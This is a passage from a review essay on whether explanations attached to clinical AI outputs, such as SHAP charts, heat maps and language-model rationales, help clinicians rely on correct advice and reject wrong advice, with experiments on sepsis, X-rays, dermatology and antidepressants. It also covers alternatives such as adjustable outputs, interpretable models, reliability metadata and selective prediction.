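The researchers suggest several reasons for the lack of effect. The recommended dose alone may already have persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion. The list of features may have been too basic, or doctors may have settled into using or ignoring it after a few cases. Some doctors commented that the listed features made no physiological sense.

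In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients. The researchers chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done. Participants had no AI for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also had a SHAP chart of the five most influential variables, and for the fourth, a chart comparing alternative treatments.

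Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when the SHAP chart accompanied its written recommendation, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time (10 of 24 decisions in each condition) with or without the chart, compared with 33% (8 of 24) when they saw no recommendation.

These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect on decisions. The cause of the higher ratings is also uncertain, because every participant saw the SHAP chart after the plain recommendation and may have just been getting used to the tool. Haas and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of explanations improving clinical performance and the quality of decisions. It can't support that claim, because agreement did not increase and nobody knew which treatments were right.

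The recordings help explain why the overall rate of agreement was so steady. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, and in three of their decisions they did not mention its recommendation. Three others followed the AI completely when they were unsure and dismissed it when they were confident. Two accepted at least part of its recommendation every time.

The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. A negotiator might accept the advice on vasopressors but not on fluids, change the dose, or agree with the plan but delay part of it. One doctor was willing to start a vasopressor, but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours to see whether they worked. The negotiators rated the AI more useful than the other participants did (4.6 versus 2.8 on the seven-point scale), although half of their decisions showed no sign of its influence.

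Negotiators also used the explanations as evidence, sometimes against the AI's recommendation. One could not see why a low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, and rejected the recommendation. Another had planned to restart a vasopressor but decided against it after the chart of alternatives showed that few clinicians had done so in similar cases.

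The question about blood urea nitrogen reveals a weakness in both experiments. The explanations showed why the model assigned a patient to a particular state, but not why patients in that state should receive a particular dose. Nagendran and colleagues listed the features on which the patient was most typical of the state, and Sivaraman and colleagues' SHAP chart showed which features had led the model to assign the patient to it. On a sepsis dashboard, the attribution bars at least break down the displayed risk score by feature, so these results are weaker evidence against attributions for risk scores than they first appear.

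### Opposite reactions among sonographers

Nicolson and colleagues tested explanations based on examples. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of images from the model's training data and marked the matching regions with heat maps.

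The model's estimate cut the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanation reduced the error to 14.3 days, raised the weight of advice from 0.65 to 0.71, and raised the share of estimates that showed appropriate reliance from 66% to 69%, but none of these changes was significant. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, which could also be due to chance. Participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates, but they were also doing the task for the third time.

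An experiment with ten people can't rule out a gain as large as the 0.11 that SHAP produced for blood orders. The participants' reactions to the explanations varied widely. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and this participant wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in the algorithm's answers. A third said that proof of the model's accuracy was the only explanation they needed.

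Nicolson and colleagues found that sonographers' age, experience and earlier views of AI did not predict who would benefit from explanations, but their opinions of the explanations did. Those who found them helpful tended to make smaller errors with them. Nagendran and colleagues found that intensive care doctors' ratings of explanations did not match how closely they followed the AI. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because one concerns accuracy and the other concerns following the AI. A doctor can find an explanation useful because it reveals a reason to reject the advice.

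### Why the results differ

The table below keeps the outcomes of the five main experiments apart.

| Study | Preference or usefulness | Trust or confidence | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues (SHAP interface) | All 30 preferred SHAP | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | Usability rose | Trust rose | Weight of advice rose |
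| Sivaraman and colleagues | Usefulness rose | AI did more for confidence | Agreement unchanged |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Low ratings | Not compared | No extra shift in dose |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Opinions split | Trust unchanged, confidence slightly up | No significant change |

Studies disagree about whether explanations change decisions partly because they measured decisions differently. Weight of advice captures small changes, such as a doctor moving from 10% to 14%. Sivaraman and colleagues' main measure counted clinicians as agreeing with the AI only if they matched it on both fluids and vasopressors, so a clinician who accepted half of the recommendation counted as disagreeing. When the researchers also counted partial matches, agreement was still similar across most conditions but slightly lower with the plain written recommendation, which might be a faint sign that the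 explanations helped.

The effect of an explanation also depends on how much clinicians already rely on the advice. Faculty members in the blood-order experiment gave the result a weight of 0.34 when it came without an explanation, so adding one could have raised that weight considerably. Two of the sonographers already agreed with the model on every image, so no explanation could have increased their agreement.

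This may be why seniority seemed to matter for blood orders. Other evidence on seniority is inconsistent. Nagendran and colleagues found little or no link between years of experience and how closely doctors followed the AI. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, less expert clinicians found the tool more helpful, even without an explanation.

Wording probably matters more. Adding the clinical interpretation increased the weight of advice by about as much as adding SHAP had, perhaps because clinicians no longer had to interpret the chart themselves. A bar may show that a low haemoglobin raised the predicted need for blood, but the reader still has to work out why that patient might need it during the operation, which a written sentence can explain.

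Rago and colleagues found that the format of an explanation can matter more than its content. They showed explanations of a cancer risk score to members of the public and to medical students. Participants reported more trust in explanations from the removal method, which measures how far the risk falls without each input, than in SHAP. But when the researchers accounted for format, the only clear difference was between the removal method written as text and SHAP drawn as a chart. They concluded that the difference in trust largely reflected a preference for text.

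The last difference is how well the explanation fits how clinicians already think. Sonographers normally estimate fetal age by measuring structures such as the head, but the model's explanations showed visual resemblances instead. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, one participant who had assumed the AI was responding to central venous pressure saw blood urea nitrogen on the explanation chart and spent extra effort trying to work out why. Participants tended to rate cases as harder when they had explanations, although the difference was not statistically significant for the SHAP chart.

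Developers could make explanations more persuasive by choosing reasons that clinicians expect. But as Nagendran and colleagues point out, a model may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors miss, and an accurate account of those patterns will often look implausible. An unfamiliar reason can also be a sign that the model has picked up something irrelevant. If developers omit such reasons, clinicians may accept more of the advice, but they lose one of the few clues that a recommendation is wrong.

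## Whether explanations help clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones

Step 5 of the argument is that clinicians who see an explanation rely more on the output when it is right and less when it is wrong. Only experiments that include wrong outputs can test this. If every output is correct, a clinician who accepts them all without reading the explanations gets a perfect score, and an explanation that encourages blind acceptance appears to help.

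The second X-ray experiment by Gaube's team, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), tested only correct advice. Annotations on the X-rays raised the accuracy of internists and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points, to the level of the radiologists. The radiologists' own gain of 3.4 points could have been due to chance. Because none of the advice was wrong, the experiment can't show whether the annotations helped the non-radiologists see the problem or only made them more willing to agree with the advice.

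*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also used only correct advice, to keep the experiment short. The blood-order experiment, in which SHAP explanations raised the weight of advice, did not score good and bad advice separately.

A full test compares decisions with and without the explanation, separately for right and wrong outputs. Suppose that adding the explanation changes clinicians' accuracy by R percentage points when the output is right and by W points when it is wrong. If p is the share of outputs that are right, then:

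average change = p × R + (1 − p) × W

Step 5 requires both R and W to be positive. If R is positive and W is negative, the explanation makes the output more persuasive whether or not it is right. Average accuracy can still rise, because most experiments use an AI that is usually right. For example, if the AI is right 80% of the time, an explanation that raises accuracy by 5 points when the output is right (R = 5) and lowers it by 10 when the output is wrong (W = −10) raises average accuracy by 2 points.

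### Heat maps and a biased model

Some regulatory guidance has recommended explanations as a protection against a model's mistakes. In 2022 and early 2023, researchers tested whether they work this way with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

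Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
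| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard one. With both models, results were slightly better when clinicians saw heat maps than when they saw the prediction alone, as expected from step 5. But with the biased model, the heat maps' benefit was only 2.3 points after rounding (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect or even made things slightly worse. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left more than a third of the harm.

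Explanations should be more likely to help when a model is biased. If the model relies on something irrelevant in the X-ray, a heat map might show it, and the clinician can check the prediction against other information about the patient.

### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested an explanation more like the one on a sepsis dashboard. They asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician made five choices without AI and twelve with a recommendation that the researchers had written. Two-thirds of the recommendations were the drug a panel of five experts rated best for the patient, and the rest were drugs the panel considered poor choices. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive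 heart disease, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs.

The recommendations came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. The first was a placebo, a sentence saying that the system used the patient's diagnostic codes. The second listed four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation. The third gave prescribing rules written by experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

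Clinicians scored 1 for choosing a best-rated drug, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. Without AI, they averaged 0.357.

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The list of features made almost no difference when the recommendation was right. When it was wrong, clinicians who saw the list averaged 0.262, the lowest average in the table and significantly below their score without AI. The average for wrong recommendations without the list was 0.298. That difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that the list made wrong recommendations more harmful, but it also provides no evidence that the list protects clinicians from them.

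These clinicians also under-relied on the recommendations. Accepting all of them would have given an average score of 0.667, but clinicians with recommendations averaged 0.356, the same as without them. They missed most of the benefit of the correct recommendations and were still misled by some of the incorrect ones. The researchers had labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model to stop participants from forming a view of the system's accuracy, so clinicians had to judge each one on its merits.

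Clinicians were about equally confident in their choices whether the recommendation was right, wrong or absent. They rated wrong recommendations only slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 against 3.52 on a five-point scale), and the type of explanation did not affect these ratings. Those who knew most about machine learning tended to find the recommendations more useful, yet clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all.

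### Boxes and typical examples on X-rays

In 2022, another group of researchers compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-ray advice. They recruited 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, and gave each one eight cases, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. Some physicians saw a box on the X-ray marking the region the advice was based on. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own.

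When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, and those shown typical examples 85.3%. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, so physicians usually accepted it or made another mistake with either explanation. The difference between these two figures could easily be due to chance, since each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. All the advice came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

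Physicians spent less time considering the advice when it came with a box, and tended to agree with it sooner, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification. The result is surprising because a box shows a physician exactly where to look, which should make the advice easier to check. The type of explanation made no reliable difference to how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were, which suggests they did not notice the effect.

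When the AI's advice was correct, the boxes helped radiologists only if its reported confidence was low, and other physicians only if it was high. Perhaps the radiologists took a low-confidence suggestion as a reason to inspect the marked area, while the other physicians needed reassurance before they would use the advice.

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, examined a wider range of explanations for clinical decision support. According to a summary by King's College London, they tested correct and incorrect recommendations with no explanation or with one of four kinds: local (about the individual recommendation), global (about the system in general), example-based or counterfactual. Participants found two of the four kinds easier to understand than the others, but the researchers concluded that explanations in general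 can lead to over-reliance, which designers need to guard against.

### Skin diagnosis by lay people

An experiment on skin images shows amplification most clearly. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, 10 of which the AI classified correctly. The figures here are from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the research on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI.

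The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. The simplest showed the AI's prediction and confidence. Each of the others added a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

On average, AI assistance raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table splits this change, in percentage points, by whether the AI was right. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

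| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Net effect when AI is right 83.3% of the time | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

For the prediction alone, the net effect is (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) ÷ 12 = 4.7 points. The AI's help and harm cancel out at a break-even accuracy of 14.6 ÷ (8.6 + 14.6) = 63%, below which people would do better without the AI.

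The language model's explanations had the best net effect of the four, but they also did the most harm when the AI was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and significantly lowered it, by 6.5 points, when the AI was wrong. By the same calculation, 6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5), they raise average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 58% of the time. A researcher who looked only at the average would recommend them, even though they made people worse at spotting the AI's mistakes.

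The heat map barely changed how people responded. It added 0.9 points when the AI was right and subtracted 0.7 points when the AI was wrong, so it did not protect people from the AI's errors.

Deferring to the AI more often raised the average score because the AI was better than the participants at this task. Someone who always agreed with it would have scored 83.3%, compared with the 75.8% that participants achieved with its help. For a task like this, telling participants to follow the AI would have worked better than any of the explanations.

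The calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to a less accurate AI, but they might come to distrust it. It also counts a missed melanoma and needless worry about a mole as equally bad.

Amplification would be much less attractive for sepsis alerts, because most of them are false. In the earlier example of a ward with 114 alerts, only 14% were true. If clinicians responded to explained alerts as these lay people responded to the language model, they would handle about 0.7 more true alerts correctly and 5.6 more false alerts incorrectly per 100 alerts. The explanation would be worthwhile only if the benefit of acting on a true alert were more than eight times the burden of acting on a false one. Clinicians probably wouldn't respond in quite the same way, but an explanation that amplifies the output can only help if the model is accurate.

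### Skin diagnosis by physicians

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The physicians looked at images of skin diseases and typed in their three most likely diagnoses, with and without an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Their first diagnosis was correct for only 11.5% of the images without the AI, and that figure rose by 21.5 percentage points with it.

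The physicians gained most from the prediction alone and least from the language model's explanations, the reverse of the order among lay people. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), MIT's account of the published article, also reports that clinicians did best without an explanation. In the preprint, however, the prediction alone's 8.1-point advantage over the language model was not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that none of the explanations clearly improved on the prediction alone.

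Wrong predictions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, and suggest that physicians check the AI against their own knowledge while lay people use it to form an initial opinion. That is plausible, but accuracy is a poor test of it here because the physicians were right about one image in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would also have over-relied on it without changing their score.

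The researchers also classed participants who were never right on an image that the AI got wrong as deferential, and this measure has a similar weakness. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would still get two such images wrong 78% of the time, and so count as deferential. This makes it harder to interpret the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. They may have been easier to persuade, but less skilled people are also more likely to meet the definition by chance.

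Medical students who did the same task deferred more often than the physicians. This fits the idea that expertise protects people, as it seemed to do for radiologists in the first X-ray experiment by Gaube's team. In both cases the protection came from what the clinicians already knew, which a hospital can't supply by adding a chart.

The language model's explanations did help physicians judge when they were likely to be right. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08). With the written explanations, the correlation was 0.49, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays weakened the relationship in those cases. This could matter in practice even though accuracy did not improve, because a physician who is wrong but knows the diagnosis is doubtful may order a test or ask a dermatologist. Among lay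 people, the same kind of explanation made confidence a worse guide to correctness when the AI was wrong.

There is also weaker evidence that participants deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis rather than after. Seeing it first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with the language model's explanations. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

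### Why explanations may fail to expose errors

An explanation can help a clinician spot a wrong output only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. Feature attributions often don't, because they divide up an alert's score the same way whether the alert is true or false.

Suppose the ward with 16 true alerts and 98 false ones adds a chart of attributions to each alert. A nurse finds the chart medically plausible for 15 of the true alerts and 88 of the false ones. Among alerts with a plausible chart, 15 of 103 are true, or 14.6%, compared with 14.0% of all alerts. The nurse learns almost nothing from a plausible chart, although it may well feel convincing. An implausible chart is more informative, since only 1 of those 11 alerts is true, but the nurse will rarely see one, and dismissing all 11 would mean missing a patient with sepsis.

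Making the explanations more accurate would not necessarily solve this. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations of medical images, found that explanations helped when their correctness matched the AI's. If the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors, people did worse. If the AI was wrong but its explanation was correct, people were more likely to agree with the wrong answer. The most helpful explanations would therefore be incorrect whenever the AI was wrong, and there is no reason to expect that from a method that faithfully describes every prediction.

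In the skin experiment, the researchers had GPT-4V explain another model's predictions, and it could give reasonable-sounding grounds for a wrong one. In one case the prediction was melanoma, but the image showed an unusual, harmless mole. GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a standard warning sign of melanoma. A lay person could see that the mole was lopsided and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

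That person has checked the stated reason without checking whether the answer is right. The feature list in the antidepressant experiment has the same problem. A psychiatrist can confirm that all four features are in the patient's history without learning whether they make the recommended drug a good choice.

To check an answer, clinicians need something that connects the evidence to the decision. The prescribing rules in the antidepressant experiment came closer to this because some covered when not to use a drug, and clinicians could compare them with the patient's history. Among clinicians who received wrong recommendations, those who saw these rules had the best average score (0.327), although the advantage could be due to chance.

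Longer reasoning may also give clinicians more to check. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received diagnostic advice from GPT-4, some of it wrong. Those who saw a detailed step-by-step argument performed better overall than those who saw a single diagnosis or a list of five possibilities with short justifications. A radiologist may notice a wrong step in such an argument, whereas an attribution chart shows only how much each feature contributed to the output.

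Showing an AI's confidence can also affect how much clinicians rely on it. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was 81% accurate. When the AI reported low confidence, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer. High confidence raised their trust but also led to over-reliance and less accurate diagnoses. A confidence score helps clinicians find errors only to the extent that the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

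Explanations help least when the model has missed something. A box on a scan can direct a radiologist to a shadow that turns out to be harmless, but a tumour the AI did not detect has no box around it. Similarly, the chart beside a low sepsis score omits any clinical sign the model missed.

### The average effect across experiments

Some experiments have found that explanations improve clinicians' accuracy beyond what they achieve with the AI's predictions alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions and 82.7% when these came with explanations, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising melanomas and recognising harmless moles. The difference was statistically significant. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. An average gain like this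 could come from accepting more right predictions, rejecting more wrong ones, or both.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which saliency maps added little to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and then to 88.5% with saliency maps, a further increase that could be due to chance.

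*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from many fields, including medicine, in which people had to choose between predefined answers. AI support with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. Compared with the same kind of AI support without explanations, the improvement was only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 54th percentile, so most of the benefit came from the AI's predictions.

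Feature attributions did slightly better than average, at 0.11 standard deviations, but the differences between types of explanation were not significant. Haag did not separate right outputs from wrong ones, so this small gain is not evidence for step 5. An explanation could produce the same gain just by making people defer more, as the language model did for lay people judging moles.

The result also depends on study quality. Studies with a high risk of bias, for example because of doubtful randomisation or selective reporting, found an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations from adding explanations. Studies with a low risk found an improvement of 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

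## Other ways to make reliance appropriate

In the most reliable of the experiments that Haag combined, adding an explanation to an AI's prediction barely improved people's decisions. A hospital could instead let clinicians adjust the output, install a model simple enough to read, show how reliable each output is, withhold doubtful outputs, or ask clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the output. As with feature attribution, the test is whether clinicians' decisions change and whether they follow right outputs more and wrong ones less.

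### Letting people adjust the output

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to keep people using a model they know makes mistakes. In one experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile scores of 20 real high-school students on a maths test. They had nine facts about each student and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could also use a statistical model, and the researchers told them it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

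Only 32% of participants who could not change the model's forecasts chose them over their own, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, with 816 online volunteers, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, and about 70% did when they could, whether the limit was 10, 5 or only 2 percentiles. In both experiments, people who could make adjustments made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used the model.

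The effect also persisted after feedback. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been, and picked a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use the model unchanged in the second round, compared with 12% of those who had to use it unchanged in the first. In the second round, people who chose limited adjustment were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, and people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2. Being able to adjust forecasts made people follow a good model more, but there is little sign that it helped them find the forecasts that were wrong.

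In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a different task and also tested transparency. Their 280 online participants predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time. About half saw charts of how the model used each of its six features. Among the 180 who had to decide whether to use the model, 73.9% chose it if they could adjust its forecasts by up to 50 bikes, and 51.1% if they could not. The charts made hardly any difference, as 63.9% chose the model with them and 60.2% without.

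People who saw the charts also made slightly smaller errors, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect that small reliably. The charts described the model in general, unlike bars that explain one patient's score. Still, the study compared the two remedies directly, and control had a much larger effect on whether people used the model.

It is less clear what control would mean on a ward, where doctors can already ignore a score. A hospital could let them edit the score within limits. But for the invented patient who has just had abdominal surgery, the model gave 26% when the right figure was 10%. A doctor allowed to move the score by at most 10 points could lower it only to 16%. Clinicians often have important information that the algorithm lacks, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help in such cases.

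### Models simple enough to read

Another option is to use models that need no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should instead design models people can understand directly. Such a model might add up a few weighted measurements, so a doctor could see the whole calculation.

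*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review that Rudin co-wrote, restates the resulting rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify, according to the review. Much depends on who has to prove what, because nobody can try every possible interpretable model.

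The dispute is about how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using a simpler model. Babic and colleagues feared that a demand for explanations would push developers towards less accurate models. Epic's switch from logistic regression to a more accurate tree ensemble seems to support this concern, but hospitals can also tune the newer version on their own patients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of complexity. A fair test would fit both kinds of model to the same inputs from the same patients.

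Even a small loss of accuracy matters when sepsis is uncommon. If a readable model on the ward of 1,000 patients caught the same 16 cases but wrongly flagged 12% of the other patients instead of 10%, staff would get about 20 more false alerts. They might accept that for a score they could check by hand, if checking it helped them catch its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, about 3,800 online volunteers estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that added up weighted features. The model used either two features or eight, and was almost equally accurate with both. Some people saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price.

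In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, but they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

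That disadvantage disappeared in two later experiments, one in which people estimated every price before they saw the model and another in which some people saw a note saying the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that people shown the weights had so much to look at that they overlooked the odd mix of rooms. A hospital could make either change without replacing an opaque model.

The volunteers were not experts, and a doctor may notice an unusual patient more readily than a layperson notices an unusual apartment. There is little evidence from clinicians. TREWS users preferred an opaque model to a rule they could check by hand, but the two alerts also differed in other ways.

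Developers can also build the explanation into a more complex model. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a neural network of this kind with 16 kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians. It charts a patient's risk over successive visits and lets the clinician click on an influential feature to see its trend. Clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence in their diagnoses, but their accuracy stayed close to the baseline. Senior clinicians used the display to challenge the model's output, while junior clinicians relied on it to organise their analysis. The study was too small to rule out a modest change in accuracy, but greater confidence is not clearly an improvement unless accuracy also rises.

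### Showing how reliable the output is

The note about the unusual apartment warned people to be careful without explaining the model. In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) argue that medical AI should provide more information of this kind. They think a doctor deciding whether to follow a recommendation mainly needs to know how reliable it is, which conventional explanations do not show. Their "reliability metadata" would describe both the system's general record and the individual output, using information such as calibrated confidence scores, alerts that a patient is unlike those in the training data, and relevant reference cases.

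For the invented patient, the screen might show two facts that a feature-attribution chart does not contain. The first is that 60 of the hospital's last 400 patients with scores between 20% and 30% had sepsis (15%), which would give the doctor reason to think the patient's score of 26% is too high. The second is a warning that the patient's combination of values was rare in the training data.

The proposal matches what many clinicians ask for, but it is less certain whether the proposal improves their decisions. Cabitza and Parimbelli report no experiment, and Rezaeian and colleagues found mixed effects from the confidence scores they tested.

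Reference cases can mislead too. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, the similar images all had the diagnosis that the AI had predicted, so they could only support the prediction, even when it was wrong. A more useful set would include similar patients whose cases the model had got wrong.

A practical objection is that many hospitals lack the data to measure a model's accuracy on their own patients, which is necessary because accuracy varies between hospitals. At a sepsis rate of 2%, a thousand patients include only 20 cases. If the model detected 16 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. The estimate becomes even less precise when it includes only patients similar to the one being treated.

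The hospital also has to establish which patients really had sepsis, and restart the count when the vendor retrains the model. A hospital that cannot do this may show a confidence score based on other hospitals' patients. That could be worse than showing no score, because it looks like the local evidence clinicians have been asking for.

### Withholding doubtful outputs

If a system can detect its unreliable outputs, it could withhold them instead of labelling them, an approach called selective prediction. Developers usually estimate its benefit by simulation, assuming that when the AI withholds a prediction, clinicians decide as they would have without any AI.

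In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Some of the team had earlier tested heat maps with a biased model. The clinicians read cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

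Each clinician did three cases without AI and then six with it. In some of those six, the model was badly wrong about at least one disease. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, still saw those predictions. The others saw a message that the model "defers to you" on that disease, along with its predictions for the other diseases. Before they started, they had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

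The table covers only the predictions that the researchers had marked for withholding, about nine in ten of which were wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its rate without AI. Missed treatment remained as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, well above its rate without AI. Overall accuracy recovered only partly, from 50% to 55%, and that gain is uncertain because Jabbour and colleagues tested each result only against the no-AI baseline.

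They suggest that clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the instructions. Diseases with a prediction may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by only 2 among those who had. Experience with these tools might therefore help, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

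A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis system, has to determine from the data alone when to return "indeterminate". A nurse who sees that word next to a septic patient's name could make the same mistake as these clinicians, and missing sepsis is usually more dangerous than a false alarm.

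Withholding some advice may also change how readily people accept the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 lay participants a series of personal finance decisions. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen questions. Everyone received advice on the last two questions. There, people who rated themselves as financially expert accepted 53.3% of the advice if the AI had earlier withheld some, and 38.2% if it had not. Among the other participants, acceptance was slightly lower when the AI had withheld advice (68.1% against 73.4%).

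Doctors might respond as the self-rated experts did, which would be encouraging for a system designed to offer advice less often and have it followed more. But all of the advice was sound, so the experiment measured whether participants accepted advice, not whether they could tell good advice from bad. Many participants had also picked a good option already, and accepting the advice only meant swapping it for an equally good one.

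### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

Cognitive forcing adds a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think for themselves. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose.

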